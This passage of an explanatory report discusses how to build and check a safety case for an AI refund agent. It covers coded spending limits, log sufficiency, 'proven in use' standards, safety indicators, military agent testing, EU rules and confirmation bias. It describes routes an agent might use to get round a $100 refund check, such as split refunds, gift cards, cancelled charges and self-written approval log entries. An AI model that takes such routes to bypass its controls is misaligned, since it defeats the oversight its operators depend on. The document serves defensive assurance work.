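| The agent still settles ordinary refunds correctly | Benchmark with and without the check | Real customers may behave differently |
| The check is active for every refund in live use | Comparison of payment records with approvals | A later update may bypass it |
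| The shop has found and closed every other way for the agent to return more than $100 | Review of incidents at this shop and elsewhere | A route that nobody has used leaves no incident |

For the third sub-claim, the payment company's records are better evidence than the check's own log, because they include refunds that bypassed the check. Suppose the agent requested 60 unapproved refunds above $100 in three months, and the payment records show none went out. By the zero-failure formula, up to about 5 percent of such requests could still get through.

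The fourth sub-claim remains the weakest. An incident review can add a route to the list but can't show that the list is complete. The agent might split a refund, send a $150 gift card or cancel the original charge. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) points out that existing policy engines judge each request separately, so they can miss a harmful sequence of permitted actions. A check that added up all refunds on an order would catch the split refund, but not the gift card.

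A check on the right total can still fail if it misreads the data. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode. It missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A shop that limits refunds per customer could similarly count one person as two.

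The weakest sub-claim limits confidence in the whole case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shop is 99 percent confident in the first sub-claim, 95 percent in the second and third, and 70 percent in the fourth. Its confidence that all four are true is then between 59 and 70 percent, depending on how the doubts overlap. Making the proof perfect would raise the lower figure only to 60 percent, while raising confidence in the fourth sub-claim to 90 percent would change the range to 79–90 percent.

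The shop could do this by closing routes instead of reviewing more incidents. If the payment company can limit the agent's credential to $100 per order and the agent has no access to gift cards, the shop can support most of the fourth sub-claim by inspecting permissions.

### Whether the records answer the question

The comparison of payments with approvals works only if the records show who approved what. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tests whether an agent's records are sufficient to answer a particular question about a decision. There are eight kinds of question:

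- who acted
- on whose authority
- what action the agent requested or carried out
- which policy applied
- what the decision was based on
- which data or resources it affected
- which versions of the model and prompt were in use
- how strongly the record can be verified

Eight of the benchmark's 64 synthetic cases have complete records. The other 56 have records with something missing or contradictory, such as a deleted approval. Solozobov applied five simple checks that look for records without examining all the details a question requires. Accepting any case with an activity trace gave the wrong answer in 48 of the 64 cases (75 percent), as did accepting any record in a valid format. Accepting any ledger entry was wrong in 32 cases (50 percent). Two stricter checks accepted only the eight complete cases.

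The benchmark damages records in seven ways, with eight cases of each, and a trace survives six of them. The 75 percent therefore follows from the benchmark's design, and these rates don't estimate how often real logs are inadequate. Solozobov also tested a more detailed scorer, which never accepted an insufficient record but classified only 56 percent of individual properties correctly. On whole cases, it did no better than the two stricter checks.

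The benchmark is still a useful warning for the refund agent. A log entry that reads "approved" does not show whether an employee approved $120 or $1,200, or whether the agent wrote the entry itself. The shop needs a record of which employee approved the refund, the order, the amount and the time, preferably in a system the agent cannot edit.

### What "proven in use" requires

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows engineers to justify some components by their operating history, a route called "proven in use". According to exida's *Proven in use*, this requires enough operating hours, a revision history, a system for reporting faults, and data on failures in the field. Omron, which makes automation equipment, adds that any difference from the earlier conditions of use calls for analysis and testing. *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a guide from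 the 61508 Association, explains that the end user must ensure that the safety system meets the standard.

For software, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) restricts the route to the two least demanding of its four safety integrity levels. It also warns that hidden internal states can change how software runs even when the recorded conditions are identical.

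*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses a hypothetical temperature sensor to show what can go wrong. The supplier has more than half a million hours of data on one software version, with no dangerous failures. It then has to replace some discontinued chips with compatible new ones but leaves the main software unchanged.

A new customer's plant exposes the sensor to extreme heat every day, while the earlier plants rarely did. The new chips raise more errors in these conditions, sometimes four at once. The earlier plants shut down after such events, which reset the software. In the new plant, the software keeps running until a buffer overflows, and the sensor fails about once every two weeks. Its target was at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, about 11 years.

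Ladkin concludes that a history supports such a claim only if the mix of inputs is identical, failure detection is perfect, and the history is long enough. In the example, the logging software was the part that failed, so it might not have recorded its own failure. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, also from 2013, Ladkin says the German committee working on the standard tried to state these conditions explicitly in it.

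For a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, Ladkin requires 300,000 failure-free hours for 90 percent confidence and 460,000 for 95 percent. But under the zero-failure formula, those totals give about 95 and 99 percent confidence.

### An agent with a new model every few months

The refund check is in the same position as the sensor's main software. Its code can stay the same for years while the model that sends requests to it changes every few months.

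| Requirement | Coded refund check | Whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged version | Possible | Only until the next model update |
| Same mix of inputs | Doubtful after a model update | Doubtful, since customers change too |
| Reliable detection of failures | Good for payments above the limit | Poor for bad advice or wrongly refused refunds |
| Enough failure-free operation | Possible if the inputs stay comparable | Starts again with each version, unless someone can justify carrying over the record |

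A very large operator could meet the requirement for hours at the lowest level. If each version stays in use for three months, 137 copies running day and night would reach 300,000 hours only as the version was retired, but 1,370 copies would reach that total in about nine days. The operator would still have to show that it detected every failure and that later use would resemble those nine days.

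Lee and colleagues note that outside companies may update a model without notice, so the system's operator can't freeze the configuration it assessed. Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that ties test results to one specific version of an agent. The certificate shows when the evidence no longer applies, but the operator has to repeat the tests after each update.

A whole agent that changes this often probably cannot qualify as proven in use. The check is more likely to qualify, especially with a proof, which holds for any mix of requests a new model sends. Operating history is then needed mainly to show that the check receives the right data and remains active.

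### Indicators tied to claims

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, suits changing systems better because it uses safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses its threshold, the claim may be false and the developers have to investigate.

The shop could set an indicator for each of its doubts. A single payment above $100 without a matching approval would show that the limit had failed. Even a $20 refund in the payment company's records with no matching decision by the check would show that something had bypassed the check. An unusual rise in gift cards could reveal a route missing from the list. Average customer satisfaction would not be a safety indicator, because it could stay high while the agent overpaid people.

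These indicators remain useful after a model update because they don't depend on the new version behaving like the old one. But an indicator that registers only actual overpayments gives no warning before the first loss. The $20 refund is more useful because it exposes the gap while the loss is small. Staged release would also limit the losses a new version could cause before an indicator detected a problem.

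### Testing military agents

In August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined agents that help military commanders gather information, plan and allocate units, which is a much harder case. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that agents weaken. One is that test evidence remains valid until someone declares a change to the system.

An agent with a memory can break this assumption without a software update. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of activity at sea as officers change shifts. It passes on its earlier inferences along with real observations, and the next officer can't tell them apart. The accumulated inferences affect the agent's behaviour, but the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

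They conclude that the published evidence does not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. Narrower claims could be supported if the methods for testing them mature:

- The agent is reliable within a stated role and context.
- Evaluators can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect.
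- The variation between repeated runs stays within a measured range.

The third of these is a claim about architectural constraints, and it covers only rules precise enough for software to execute, such as "block refunds above $100 without approval." A commander's intent is usually closer to "treat customers fairly," which is too imprecise to enforce this way, so enforcing a few exact rules would leave much of the mission uncovered.

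For agents that change in service, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the tested system and periodically giving it a sample of live inputs. If the copy and the working agent behave differently, the operator should investigate. They also want evidence to have expiry conditions and remaining uncertainties to have a named owner.

Their conclusions come from published methods and the general properties of agents, not from tests of fielded military systems. The public record they reviewed is mostly American, British and NATO material, and classified work may fill some of the gaps. Their point about memory still applies directly to a refund agent that remembers earlier conversations.

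### What EU law will require

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from their use after release, so that they can identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Providers must also include a written monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by September 2, 2027.

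In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The amendment gives no separate date for monitoring, but that duty should take practical effect on the same dates because it concerns high-risk systems. As of early December 2026, operators have at least a year to prepare.

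Systems already on the market before those dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. An agent that receives a new model every few months could be covered if regulators count a new model as a significant design change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

The shop's refund agent would probably not be covered. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* mentions high-risk uses including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management. Ordinary refunds don't resemble any of these, so the shop would most likely be collecting its evidence voluntarily.

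### The objection from confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for this and argues that analysts should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe. For example, after a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, the official review found that work on the aircraft's safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

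A team that has just built a refund agent has a similar incentive. It can fill every row of the table with favourable evidence and understate the doubts enough that none delays the launch.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby respond to this problem in their Assurance 2.0 approach by making doubts a formal part of the case. They use the term "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim or argument might be wrong. The team must investigate each defeater and then answer it with evidence, change the system or the claim, or justify accepting the remaining risk. Reviewers can then examine the rejected doubts as well as the supporting evidence.

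This is a good but incomplete reply, because a team can still list only the doubts it knows how to answer. The shop could ask people who did not build the agent to find a route that makes it return $101, and pay them for each route they find. If doubt about undiscovered routes remains, whoever approves the launch could limit the total amount the agent can return in a day.
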